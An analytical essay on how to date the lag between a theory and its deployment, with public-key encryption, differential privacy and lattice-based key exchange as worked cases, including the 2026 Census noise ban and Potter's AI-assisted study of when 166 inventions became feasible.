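Public-key encryption, which removes the need to share a secret key in advance, has a much more specific goal than "electricity". Ellis argued in a secret GCHQ report in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he had no usable method. In November 1973, GCHQ mathematician Clifford Cocks found one that was essentially a version of what is now called RSA.

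Diffie and Hellman published their paper in November 1976 without knowing of GCHQ's earlier work, which the agency did not disclose until December 1997. They had a working method for agreeing on a key, but no complete system for encrypting messages with a public key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised one, RSA, in 1977. Semantic security, which gave the field a lasting definition of what encryption should hide, came several years later.

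With the end fixed at 1995, when encrypted browser connections reached shoppers, the candidate starts give these lags:

| Start | Year | Known publicly at the time? | Years to 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis states the idea | 1970 | No | 25 |
| Cocks finds a method | 1973 | No | 22 |
| Diffie and Hellman publish | 1976 | Yes | 19 |
| Rivest, Shamir and Adleman announce RSA | 1977 | Yes | 18 |

The choice changes the lag by seven years, compared with 287 for the ECG. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons remarked that multiplying two large numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. RSA relies on this fact, but Jevons was not proposing a cipher, so his remark fails as a starting point for the same reason as Franklin's. Counting from 1874 would make the lag 121 years.

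Whether Ellis's idea can start the count is a more difficult question. It meets the definition of a first idea because it is the earliest known written statement of the goal, and it shows that somebody could have had the idea in 1970. But web encryption grew out of the public work of 1976 and 1977, not out of Ellis's report, and GCHQ kept its own version secret until two years after the browser connection was in use. If Ellis had never written his report, shoppers would presumably have had encrypted connections in the same year.

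A secret discovery should start the count only for uses by people who had access to it. Otherwise the measured lag depends on when governments open their archives. The 1997 disclosure of Ellis's 1970 report would have lengthened the lag to public web encryption from 19 years to 25, even though it changed nothing about how the technology reached the public. That lag should start in 1976, but Ellis's report could start a lag to GCHQ's own use of the idea. Historians who want to know when the idea first occurred to anyone can still give 1970 if they say they are answering a different question.

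It is harder to decide whether to start the count at work that was obscure but not secret. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way for strangers to agree on a key in a course project in 1974, but he got little encouragement and his paper wasn't published until 1978. He was in contact with Diffie and Hellman by 1976, and Hellman later argued that their key-exchange method should carry Merkle's name as well. Starting in 1974 is defensible and adds only two years to the lag.

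The secret history is still useful evidence about the stage between an idea and a working method. That stage took nearly four years at GCHQ, but public researchers needed only about one year after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Cocks has said he needed no more than an evening once a colleague described the problem to him. Most of the four years apparently passed before the problem reached someone with the right background in number theory, and secrecy limited how many such people could hear about it.

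## Starting the count at the correct definition or the first efficient construction

RSA gave the public a way to encrypt messages in 1977, but nobody could yet prove that it hid them, because nobody had defined exactly what an eavesdropper must be unable to learn. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced such a definition, called semantic security, in 1982. It requires that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper work out anything about the original.

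An equivalent definition is easier to test. An attacker chooses two messages, somebody encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme passes if no attacker with realistic computing power guesses correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time. RSA as first published fails because it always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. An attacker who suspects the message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext.

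The argument for starting at the definition is based on examples like this. Before 1982, people could try to break a scheme, but they could not show that it met its goal, because the goal had not been formally defined. Counting from the definition measures how long it took to deliver a scheme once people could check whether it met its goal.

### From a survey trick to a definition of privacy

Differential privacy took longer to find its definition. In 1965 Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed a way to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. Each person gets a spinner that points to group A with probability *p* and to group B otherwise. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it points to their own group. If a share π of the population belongs to A, the chance of a "yes" is

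π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

The interviewer knows *p* and how many people say yes, and can use these to estimate π without being able to tell who belongs to which group. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If half the population is in A and *p* is 0.75, the survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers.

Warner wanted to remove the bias that evasive answers cause, and did not offer a general definition of privacy. Half a century later, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of Warner's method.

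In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius set the more ambitious goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. This is close to semantic security, which was defined five years later. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that databases cannot meet Dalenius's goal. In Dwork's example, exact heights are sensitive, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and somebody already knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The published average then reveals Gross's height, even if she is not in the database.

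Encryption can achieve the same goal because the eavesdropper and the recipient are different people, and only the recipient has the key. A database has to provide its users with new information, and any of them may be the attacker.

Security researchers largely dropped the subject for two decades after about 1980. Interest revived in 2000, when Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant proposed measuring privacy by the amount of noise added to each value. A 2001 paper showed that this measure did not account for what an attacker could infer from the distribution of the values. In 2003 Alexandre Evfimievski and colleagues pointed out that an average measure also allows rare but serious breaches, and proposed limiting the worst case.

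That year Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that privacy needs far more noise than people had assumed. Suppose a database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each person, and answers every question of the form "how many people in this group have a 1?" with an error of at most *E*. An attacker searches for any list of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. At least one exists, because the true list fits.

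For the group of people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit on the attacker's list is 0, the true count and the attacker's count are both within *E* of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2*E*. The attacker's count for this group is 0, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same argument applies to people whose true bit is 0 but who are listed as 1, so the attacker gets at most 4*E* people wrong in total. If the database covers 10,000 people and the errors in its answers never exceed 25, the attacker recovers at least 99% of the secret bits.

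This version of the attack needs an impossible number of questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version that works unless the noise is around √*n* or more, where *n* is the number of people in the database. Dwork told Angwin of the news site The Markup that the pair had thought their result meant the end of private data analysis. Dwork had been thinking about Hotmail, which had about 500 million users, and realised that nobody could ask it 500 million questions without being noticed. If the database stops answering early enough, noise well below √*n* is enough. For Hotmail, √*n* is about 22,000, which is small compared with a count in the millions.

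In March 2006, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith presented the definition of differential privacy that is still used, calling it ε-indistinguishability. The name "differential privacy" followed in July. Under this definition, one person's record can make any set of results at most e^ε times as likely.

The definition compares what happens when a person's record is in the data with what happens when it isn't, whereas Dalenius had compared what people know before and after seeing the results. A study may show that smoking causes cancer and lead insurers to raise a smoker's premiums, but this would happen whether or not the smoker took part. The definition does not count this as a breach, so the impossibility proof does not rule the definition out. The guarantee also holds whatever else an attacker knows or later finds out.

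The use of a ratio also matters. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the March paper, considers a procedure that publishes a small random share of the records in full. If the share is 1%, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any set of results by at most one percentage point, but in a database of 10,000 people, about 100 lose their privacy completely. A limit on the ratio of probabilities rules this procedure out, because a result that contains someone's record has probability zero if that person is not in the data, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality.

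Privacy losses also add up. If two hospitals each publish statistics with a loss of ε, a patient of both faces a total loss of at most 2ε. Dwork and colleagues note that many natural definitions of privacy lack this property.

The paper gave both the definition and an efficient method. The database calculates the most that one person could change the answer, divides that by ε, and adds random noise of about the resulting size. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise added to a count does not grow with the number of people.

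Warner's method also satisfies the definition, with ε = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.75, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, which is the figure *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives for a version that uses coin flips. At this ε, Warner's method has a standard error of about 87 when counting the members of group A among 10,000 people. The 2006 method has a standard error of about 1.3, but that method requires people to trust somebody with their true answers.

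### Nobody can be sure that a new definition is the right one

The choice of start makes a large difference for differential privacy. By 2008 the US Census Bureau was using a variant of it in a public mapping tool. That was 43 years after Warner, 31 after Dalenius and 2 after the 2006 definition.

Warner's work is the weakest of these starting points. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) finds that neither Warner's nor Dalenius's early work appears to have had much influence on the research that began more than 25 years later. If so, they resemble Ellis's secret report on public-key encryption, which came first but did not lead to the technology people used. Dalenius's work is a somewhat stronger starting point, because Dwork credits the proof that his goal was impossible with motivating differential privacy. But researchers modeled the definitions they tried between 2003 and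 2005 on semantic security, so the 1982 work on encryption may have mattered more than either Warner's or Dalenius's.

Even the date of the definition is open to argument, because Dwork and colleagues describe their basic definition as the same as Evfimievski's from 2003, adapted to databases that answer a series of questions. Starting in 2003 would make the lag five years instead of two. The later date seems better, since the 2003 version covered only a limited form of one approach, in which people's data are randomised before anyone analyses them.

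Forecasters have a harder problem than historians because they don't know which definition later work will keep. In 1978 a forecaster could reasonably have treated Dalenius's goal as the definition and started counting. The proof that nobody could meet that goal came 28 years later. Between 2000 and 2005, researchers proposed at least five more approaches to defining privacy, and a forecaster who trusted each new one would have restarted the count about once a year.

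Doubts about the definition continued after 2006. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that deleting a person's record may not hide the evidence that they took part. If Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, removing Bob's record leaves their friendship in the data. Others proposed stronger definitions for data in which people's records are related. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors, replied that people may be entitled to privacy for the data they own but not for everything others can infer about them.

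Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, count more than 200 formulations of differential privacy. The most widely used variant allows a small additional probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. Most people would still say that later work kept the 2006 definition, because the variants modify it rather than abandon it. But that is a judgment about how much a definition can change and still be the same one.

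Semantic security, defined in 1982, protects against an attacker who only listens. By the early 1990s cryptographers had added a stronger definition for attackers who can also submit their own ciphertexts for decryption, and modern standards aim to meet that one. Counting from the stronger definition would start the lag for public-key encryption about a decade later.

A forecaster can ask whether anything useful could satisfy a new definition, whether the definition holds up against an attacker with outside knowledge, and whether two results that are each safe remain safe when combined. Dalenius's goal fails the first test, and Agrawal and Srikant's measure fails the second. But these tests were harder to identify when those definitions were proposed. A paper on how rival privacy definitions fail when results are combined appeared only in 2008. Passing every known test is evidence that a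 definition will last, but it doesn't give a forecaster a date.

### Why engineers would start at the construction

Engineers can't deploy a definition, or a method that needs more resources than their system can spare. Jason Crawford makes a similar, more general argument in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*. Crawford would start the count only when an invention is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. A proof of concept is not enough, since early light bulbs burned out too quickly and early threshing machines broke down too often to be useful. Crawford was once surprised that navies took until the late 1700s to adopt flag signalling, but was less surprised after learning that ships first had to carry telescopes to read the flags from a distance.

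A reader of the essay objected that this model is hard to falsify because it can explain any delay. That is a fair criticism of its use in history, where anyone determined to find a missing component probably will. The criticism is weaker in cryptography, because researchers publish their key sizes and others can check whether a network could carry keys that large.

Lattice-based key exchange shows how far those sizes can fall. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that certain random lattice problems are at least as hard as the worst cases of related ones. Cryptographers need this because they choose keys at random, and a problem that is hard only in rare cases would leave most keys weak. Ajtai and Dwork built an encryption scheme on the result in 1997. *Classical Cryptosystems In A Quantum Setting*, a 2004 survey, judged it of no practical interest because it encrypted one bit at a time and produced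 very long ciphertexts. Reducing the parameters did not help, because Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern had shown in 1998 that this made the scheme insecure.

Oded Regev's 2005 scheme was the next large step. The public key is the set of noisy equations described earlier, **b** = **As** + **e**, and **s** stays secret. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds half the modulus, the fixed number used to take remainders. The receiver knows **s** and subtracts its contribution. The result is close to zero if the bit was 0 and close to half the modulus if it was 1.

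In *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, a later version of the 2005 paper, Regev (2024) gives the saving in terms of *n*, the length of the secret list. If we ignore smaller factors, the size of the public key fell from *n*⁴ to *n*², and the factor by which encryption enlarges a message fell from *n*² to *n*.

In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev published a version based on rings, a type of algebraic structure. Each row of its table **A** is the row above shifted by one place, with a change of sign where a number wraps around. This means *n* numbers describe a table of *n*². One multiplication produces *n* useful numbers instead of one, so the sender can encrypt many bits together. Kyber followed in 2017 as a compromise between the compact ring table and Regev's unstructured one. Its middle version builds the table from a three-by-three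 grid of smaller ring blocks.

The table below applies the published growth rates to *n* = 768 with 12 bits per number, the values used in the middle version of Kyber as later standardised. The first three rows are rough estimates that show the scale of each step, because the older schemes would have needed different parameters. The last row gives actual sizes.

| Year | Method | Public key | Ciphertext carrying a 32-byte key |
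|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | Earlier schemes with comparable proofs | 520 gigabytes | 230 megabytes |
| 2005 | Regev's scheme | 885 kilobytes | 295 kilobytes |
| 2010 | Ring version | 1.2 kilobytes | 2.3 kilobytes |
| 2017 | Kyber | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |

Kyber's public key contains 768 numbers of 12 bits each, which take 1,152 bytes, and a 32-byte seed from which both sides generate the table **A**. Regev had already pointed out that the key shrinks to about *n* if all users share the same random table, so the 885 kilobytes were avoidable in 2005. The ciphertexts were still long, and the ring version removed most of that excess length.

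The extra structure might also help an attacker, so some cryptographers prefer not to use it. FrodoKEM, a modern method based on unstructured lattices, has a public key of about 15.6 kilobytes, which is 13 times as large as the key for Kyber's middle version at a similar security level. That is still small enough for many uses.

### "Efficient" depends on the hardware and the job

When lattice methods became efficient depends on their use as well as their sizes. *Cryptographic Protocols under Quantum Attacks* (2011) calls Regev's scheme simple and efficient because encrypting requires only additions, while *LWE from Non-commutative Group Rings* (2016) calls it inefficient, mainly because it enlarges messages so much. The 2011 work considers the scheme as a way to commit to single bits in a theoretical protocol, where long ciphertexts matter less. They would matter more for a browser that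 has to send a key to every website, so the 2016 assessment fits that use better.

Hardware also changes the answer. An 885-kilobyte key would take about two minutes to send over a 56-kilobit modem of the late 1990s. On a 50-megabit connection it takes about 0.14 seconds, slightly less than Kyber's key would have taken on the modem. Regev's original scheme could therefore seem practical on today's connections, even though its mathematics has not changed since 2005. The construction date should be based on the hardware of the time, or the start of the count will move earlier as computers improve.

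Engineers can also make a slow method practical by using it less. In Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* (2013), the cryptographer Yevgeniy Dodis says public-key encryption of short messages is up to 100 times slower than encryption with a shared secret key. The standard solution is to use the slow method once, to send a new secret key, and the fast method for everything else. If a conversation contains 10,000 short messages, one slow operation adds about 1% to the total encryption time. Dodis also said that fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, was still too slow to be feasible in 2013, four years after Craig Gentry published the first construction.

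For lattice-based key exchange, 2010 is a reasonable construction date because the ring version reduced both the key and the ciphertext to a few kilobytes. Someone who wants a complete, tested design would choose 2017, and someone with a fast network and little data to send might accept 2005. These dates span 12 years, while the candidate first dates for public-key encryption, from Ellis to RSA, span seven.

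### Potter's study of 166 inventions

In 2026, Brian Potter had Claude, Anthropic's language model, estimate when people could first have built each of 166 inventions. For each one, Claude estimated the earliest plausible date and the date from which building it would have been straightforward. The gap between either date and the first working example shows how long the invention was feasible before anyone built it.

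Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a May 2026 commentary on the study, reports that most of the inventions could not have come much earlier than they did. The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s, roughly 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. By this standard, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning came fairly late.

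Using two dates is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because "possible with luck and great effort" and "easy for a competent engineer" can be many years apart. Potter also published the prompt and the full output for every invention, so readers can check any date they doubt. But the model's training data includes how each invention came about, and histories of technology usually explain an invention by whatever came just before it. A model trained on those histories may treat a convenient component as a necessary one, which would make the waits look too short. Running the same prompt again would not reveal this bias, because the training data would be the same.

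Potter's result is also not evidence of fast deployment, because each gap ends at a working example, which is close to where a count from the efficient construction begins. The gap for the airplane, for example, leaves out the 11 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the first scheduled passenger airline flight in 1914. People eventually made all 166 inventions in the study, so it cannot show how often a feasible idea goes unused.

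The method would be hard to apply to mathematics. A statistician in 1965 could have understood the inequality that defines differential privacy, and the 2006 method draws its noise from the Laplace distribution, named after a mathematician who died in 1827. The theory came at least 41 years late if only the mathematical tools count as components, but within three years of becoming feasible if researchers also needed semantic security as a model and Dinur and Nissim's attack as a warning. Potter's question is easier to answer for an aeroplane because an engine is clearly a necessary component.

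### When the construction comes first

So far the definition has mostly come before the efficient construction, or with it. But RSA's inventors published it five years before Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security, so the interval from definition to construction, called *b* earlier, is −5 years. Warner's method preceded the definition of differential privacy by 41 years, and *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) also notes that the formal concept came decades after the method.

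Lattice-based encryption inherited its definition, semantic security, which was already 14 years old when Ajtai published the first idea. The interval from first idea to definition, *a*, is therefore −14 years. NTRU, a practical lattice scheme, was published in 1998. *LWE from Non-commutative Group Rings* calls it the first successful lattice-based system, but its inventors had no proof like Regev's that breaking it would mean solving the hardest lattice problems. If the count is for lattice encryption in general, the first efficient construction arguably came seven years before Regev's theory and 12 before the ring version.

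| Construction | Year | Definition | Year | Definition to construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's survey method | 1965 | Differential privacy | 2006 | −41 |
| RSA | 1977 | Semantic security | 1982 | −5 |
| Noise matched to the question | 2006 | Differential privacy | 2006 | 0 |
| NTRU | 1998 | Semantic security | 1982 | 16 |
| Ring-based lattice encryption | 2010 | Semantic security | 1982 | 28 |

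Averaging the last column gives about zero years, which describes none of the cases well. A negative interval means that engineers had something to use before theorists could say what it guaranteed, so averaging it with a positive one hides the difference between two kinds of delay.

The RSA row also depends on how strictly "achieves the property" is read. Plain RSA does not achieve semantic security, as the yes-or-no attack shows. Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 scheme does, but it turns each bit into a number hundreds of digits long. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published an efficient way to add random padding to RSA, with a security proof that relied on an idealised assumption about one of its components. If the strict reading is used and the count ends there, the interval is 12 years instead of −5.

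A drawback of the strict reading is that the count would begin at a method the product did not use, because the encrypted browser connections of 1995 used an older form of padding without such a proof. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the older padding by sending a server many altered messages and observing which ones it rejected. By then, shoppers had relied for three years on encryption that worked but did not provide all the security they needed.

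The better starting point depends on how the measurement will be used. Someone forecasting when a technology will exist can start at the first efficient method, even if nobody can yet prove that it works. Someone who needs a guarantee needs both a definition and an efficient method that meets it, so the count should begin at whichever came later. That start is 1994 instead of 1977 for public-key encryption, and 2010 for lattice-based key exchange.

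## Ending the count at a first product, a standard or default use

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, gave shoppers encrypted connections in 1995. More than 20 years passed before browsers loaded most pages over encrypted connections. Two historians who agree on when public-key encryption began can therefore give dates two decades apart for its arrival in practice.

The first product is the best end point for someone asking whether a theory can work outside research. It shows somebody solved the practical problems well enough for strangers to rely on the result, and its date doesn't depend on how quickly other organisations follow. But a first product may have very few users, and there may never be a second.

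A standard lets people adopt a method without the inventors' help. Until one exists, a company that wants its software to work with a competitor's has to copy the competitor or negotiate. Standards bodies date their documents, so the publication of a standard is the easiest end point to check, though nobody has to use the standard.

Default use is the most important end point for measuring how many people a theory protects, because few people change their security settings. The date of default use can shift by years depending on whether one counts users, connections or messages.

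| Technology | First product | Standard | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | 1995 | 1999 | 2016 by page loads, 2026 by browser setting |
| End-to-end encrypted email | 1991 | 1998 | Not reached |
| Differential privacy | 2008 | None (official guidance in 2025) | 2021 in the US census, banned from new releases in 2026 |
| Lattice-based key exchange | 2016 as a trial, 2022 at the latest in regular use | 2024 | 2024 by browser setting, 2025 by traffic |

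### Web encryption took two decades to become normal

Microsoft soon supported Netscape's system, SSL, so competing browsers could use it before any standards body had approved it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, took over the design and issued a modestly revised version, TLS 1.0, in January 1999. This standard mostly confirmed existing practice, and a lag measured to that date includes four years in which shoppers already had the product.

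Encrypted pages first made up more than half of page loads in Chrome on desktop computers in late 2016, and in Firefox a few months later. The obstacles were practical rather than mathematical. A website needs a certificate to prove its identity, and for years most owners had to pay for one and install it by hand. Many saw no reason to do so for pages that didn't take payments. Fischer, Trummová and colleagues (2024), in *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products*, credit much of the later spread to Let's Encrypt, which gives certificates away, and Certbot, which automates the installation.

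The other candidate for default use is the warning that Chrome now shows before it opens an unencrypted public page. Google introduced it as an option in 2022, and DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed on 21 October 2026 that it had shipped as the default, as planned. Chrome had previously labelled such pages "Not Secure", but only after the browser had connected and exposed the user's data. The label never appeared when a brief unencrypted step led straight to an encrypted page.

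The default warning still leaves out private addresses, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal site, because certificates for these are hard to get. Including private sites lowers the encrypted share of page loads on Linux from nearly 97% to 84%, according to Thompson and colleagues.

The appropriate end point is 2016 for measuring when a typical connection became safe and 2026 if every connection needs to be safe, although users can still click through the warning. Using the later date adds ten years to the lag.

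### Encrypted email had products and standards but few users

The program PGP brought public-key encryption to email in 1991, four years before Netscape brought it to online shopping. PGP encrypts messages end to end, so that only the sender and recipient can read them. *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt* (bfswa, 2025) recounts that the IETF published specifications for both PGP's format and a rival, S/MIME, in 1998. If the count ends at a first product or a standard, encrypted email did about as well as web encryption.

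Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022), in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, measured later use at one large university by examining 81.6 million emails from 37,089 users over 27 years. Only 0.06% of the messages, about 49,000, were encrypted, and 5.46% of users had ever used either system. The same tools can also sign a message, which proves who sent it but leaves it readable. Users signed 2.8% of messages, nearly 50 times the share they encrypted. Signing is easier because only the sender needs a key.

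One university may not be typical, and a 27-year average could hide growth in later years. Those caveats do less to explain another finding by Stransky and colleagues. Two S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so had everything they needed, still encrypted an average of only 3.36% of their emails to each other. Getting keys is clearly not the only obstacle. People who read their mail in more than one program also encrypted less, presumably because every program needs a copy of the key.

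Many email providers now encrypt messages by default as they travel between servers. The providers can still read the messages, so the date this began cannot serve as the missing end point for end-to-end encryption. End-to-end encrypted email is a censored case whose lag, measured from Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, had reached 50 years by 2026 and was still growing.

In 2016, the messaging app WhatsApp finished making end-to-end encryption the default for about a billion users. A historian who asks when public-key theory first protected most people's private messages could reasonably use that date instead of looking for one in email.

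### What happens between a paper and a product

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 21 cryptography experts, each with at least ten years' experience, about why so much research never reaches users. They inferred a five-stage path from the answers: researchers design a method, a standards body specifies it, programmers write a reusable library, a company builds the library into a product, and people use the product. Much of the delay seems to arise because nobody has much reason to do the work between these stages.

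Universities and funders mostly reward papers. One interviewee said that "practical impact does not get you papers at CRYPTO", a leading cryptography conference. Another described spending three years flying to meetings to refine a standard and getting little academic credit for it. Companies also gain little from making a standard clear, since a clear standard saves their competitors money.

Participants in standards work sometimes disagree about what a standard should do. Late in the drafting of TLS 1.3, the successor to Netscape's SSL that the IETF published in 2018, a group representing about 100 large American financial firms asked to bring back an older way to exchange keys. This would have let the firms monitor their own traffic cheaply, but it would also have let anyone who later stole a server's key decrypt old recordings of its traffic. The firms lost, but such disputes take time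 and have little to do with whether the theory works.

The next obstacle is code, which researchers often write to show how fast their method runs. One interviewee complained that they remove the safety checks to make it faster. Makers of cheap connected devices then copy this code into their products, sometimes with no one on staff who can tell whether it is sound.

Finally, people may not want the result. Encrypted mail makes it harder to search old messages or recover them after losing a password, and some interviewees thought users were right to resist. Employers may need access to staff email, and providers need to filter spam. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come when an existing product adds protection that users don't notice, as WhatsApp did. This fits the contrast between the web and email, since a browser and a website can agree on a key without involving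 the user, but users of PGP and S/MIME have to manage keys themselves.

The interviews don't show how many years each stage takes. Most interviewees had succeeded in getting cryptography adopted, and 18 of the 21 were recruited through other interviewees' recommendations, so the study has the same survivorship bias as the histories it helps to explain. No single interviewee described the whole path, and Fischer and colleagues call the path a hypothesis.

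These stages have no fixed order. SSL was a product before it was a standard. One interviewee had worked on a widely adopted protocol whose designers found the IETF process so painful that they gave up before the protocol was standardised. Ending the count at standardisation would classify that protocol as undeployed.

### Lattice methods reached users before the final standard

In July 2016 Google added a ring-based lattice key exchange to a small share of connections between Chrome and Google's servers. This trial probably shouldn't count as a first product, though it is the earliest candidate. The new method ran alongside an ordinary one, so users would have been no worse off if somebody had broken it, and Google ended the experiment within months.

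OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote computers, is a stronger candidate for the end point. In April 2022 its developers made a lattice method from the NTRU family part of the default key exchange. They kept an older method alongside it in case the new one proved weak, but OpenSSH was ordinary software that people used for their work.

The US standards agency NIST published its lattice standard, ML-KEM, in August 2024. Chrome had turned on a draft version, Kyber, by default for desktop users that April, so a lag measured to Chrome's default ends four months earlier than one measured to the standard. Moving early made a little extra work for Google, because the final version was incompatible with the draft and Chrome had to replace Kyber with ML-KEM later that year.

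A browser can use the new method only if the website's server also supports it, so measuring use by traffic gives a later end date. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for a large share of the world's websites, reported in October 2025, 14 months after the standard was published, that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange. The figure covers only connections between visitors and Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare may still use an older key exchange method when it fetches the page from the website's own server.

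| End event | Date | Months after the NIST standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH default | April 2022 | −28 |
| Chrome desktop default | April 2024 | −4 |
| NIST standard | August 2024 | 0 |
| Half of Cloudflare's human traffic | October 2025 | 14 |

Web encryption took about 17 years to go from its standard to half of page loads. Lattice key exchange moved much faster, partly because it upgraded an existing system. A few companies controlled the browsers and many of the servers, and users had nothing to learn. Deployment was also urgent because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once a large quantum computer exists. Its speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast a theory that needs a new kind of product will be deployed.

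An official standard doesn't guarantee adoption. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, approved a standard for lattice-based encryption in 2008, but few systems adopted it. The standardization date is therefore arguably 2008 for lattice-based encryption in general, but it is 2024 for the method that browsers use.

Key exchange is also only part of a secure connection, because a website must prove its identity too. Google said in December 2026 that a full move to quantum-resistant methods would need a new type of certificate, which it expected certificate companies to offer early in 2027. If the end point is a web that a quantum computer can't attack, it has not yet been reached.

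### Differential privacy became a default and then lost it

The Census Bureau began using differential privacy in OnTheMap, its public map of commuting patterns, in 2008, according to *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026). Google began using a descendant of Warner's survey method to collect statistics from Chrome in 2014, and Apple announced its own system for iPhones in 2016. Both companies collected this data from people who had agreed to share it. These were large products, but they don't meet the definition of default use.

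The 2020 census counts as default use of differential privacy, at least within the census. The Census Bureau added differentially private noise to the detailed population counts it released in August 2021, and nobody had to ask for the protection. NIST published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy in March 2025. They help a buyer judge a product, but they don't specify a method for others to implement, so the entry for a standard should probably stay empty.

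NIST and the Census Bureau both belong to the US Department of Commerce. Fifteen months after the guidelines appeared, the department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, banned adding random noise to any statistics from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The two agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding them or merging small areas, and may withhold figures as a last resort. BEA had been about to start adding noise when the order stopped it.

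According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers only new products. The published 2020 figures stand, so the people counted that year keep whatever protection the noise gave them. Some employment statistics may also continue with noise until the Bureau updates its agreements with the states that supply the data. OnTheMap is in that family of products, but the Bureau has not said what will happen to it. The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy for the 2030 census but no longer plans to.

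The two sides disagree about whether the theory failed. The Bureau says the noise raised concerns that its statistics had become less accurate and less trustworthy. Dwork and the other signatories blame political interests and argue that the permitted methods give worse data, weaker privacy or both.

A simplified version of their example shows how rounded-up categories can leak. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide individual firms, the agency publishes only totals that combine two of them:

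- North Bend's brewery and bottler employ 50 people.
- The two bottlers employ 30.
- North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, the only two publicly owned firms, employ 40.

Adding the first and third totals counts North Bend's brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the second total removes the bottlers, so the brewery employs (50 + 40 − 30) ÷ 2 = 30 people. Anyone can work out this exact figure, even though no published total covered the brewery alone. Adding random noise to the totals would have left the answer uncertain.

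Withdrawing a method can end its default use but doesn't change the date of its first product, which here is 2008. One option is to keep 2021 as the end date for default use and record the 2026 ban beside it. Another is to require default use to last for a minimum period. If that minimum were five years, the census's use would fall about two months short, and the case would be censored again.

Keeping the date and adding the withdrawal seems better. Otherwise one government's order would erase the measured lag and the next government's could restore it, even though the history of how the theory reached the census had not changed. But a forecaster who needs protection to be in place in a particular year has to estimate both the date of first use and the chance that the protection will still be there that year.

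### Deployment in name only

A product can be labeled with a theory's name even though its settings are too weak to provide the protection the theory makes possible. Ending the count at such a nominal deployment gives a date that looks sound, even though the product provides very little protection.

The 1995 date for web encryption has this problem outside the United States. American export rules limited the version Netscape could sell abroad to 40-bit secret keys, while the domestic version used 128-bit keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one 40-bit connection in eight days by trying keys on idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2⁸⁸ times as many. The United States relaxed its rules in 2000, so a strict count for foreign shoppers might end as late as that year.

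Standards can be nominal too. In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) points out that DES, an encryption standard that the US government adopted in 1977, had a key short enough to exploit, and argues that repeated denials of this weakness delayed stronger ciphers for decades. In that case, an official standard may have postponed real protection.

For differential privacy, everything depends on ε, the limit on how much one person's record can affect the results. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that somebody's record is in the data. After seeing the results, the attacker can be at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) certain:

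| ε | Most that one record can multiply a probability | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software in 2017 and found that it allowed a total privacy loss (ε) of up to 16 a day, although each item Apple collected had an ε of only 1 or 2. Apple disputed the analysis. The Census Bureau set a total ε of 17.14 for the population counts in its 2021 release, after data users complained that stricter settings distorted the figures. At that level, the formal guarantee allows an attacker to become almost certain about a person's data.

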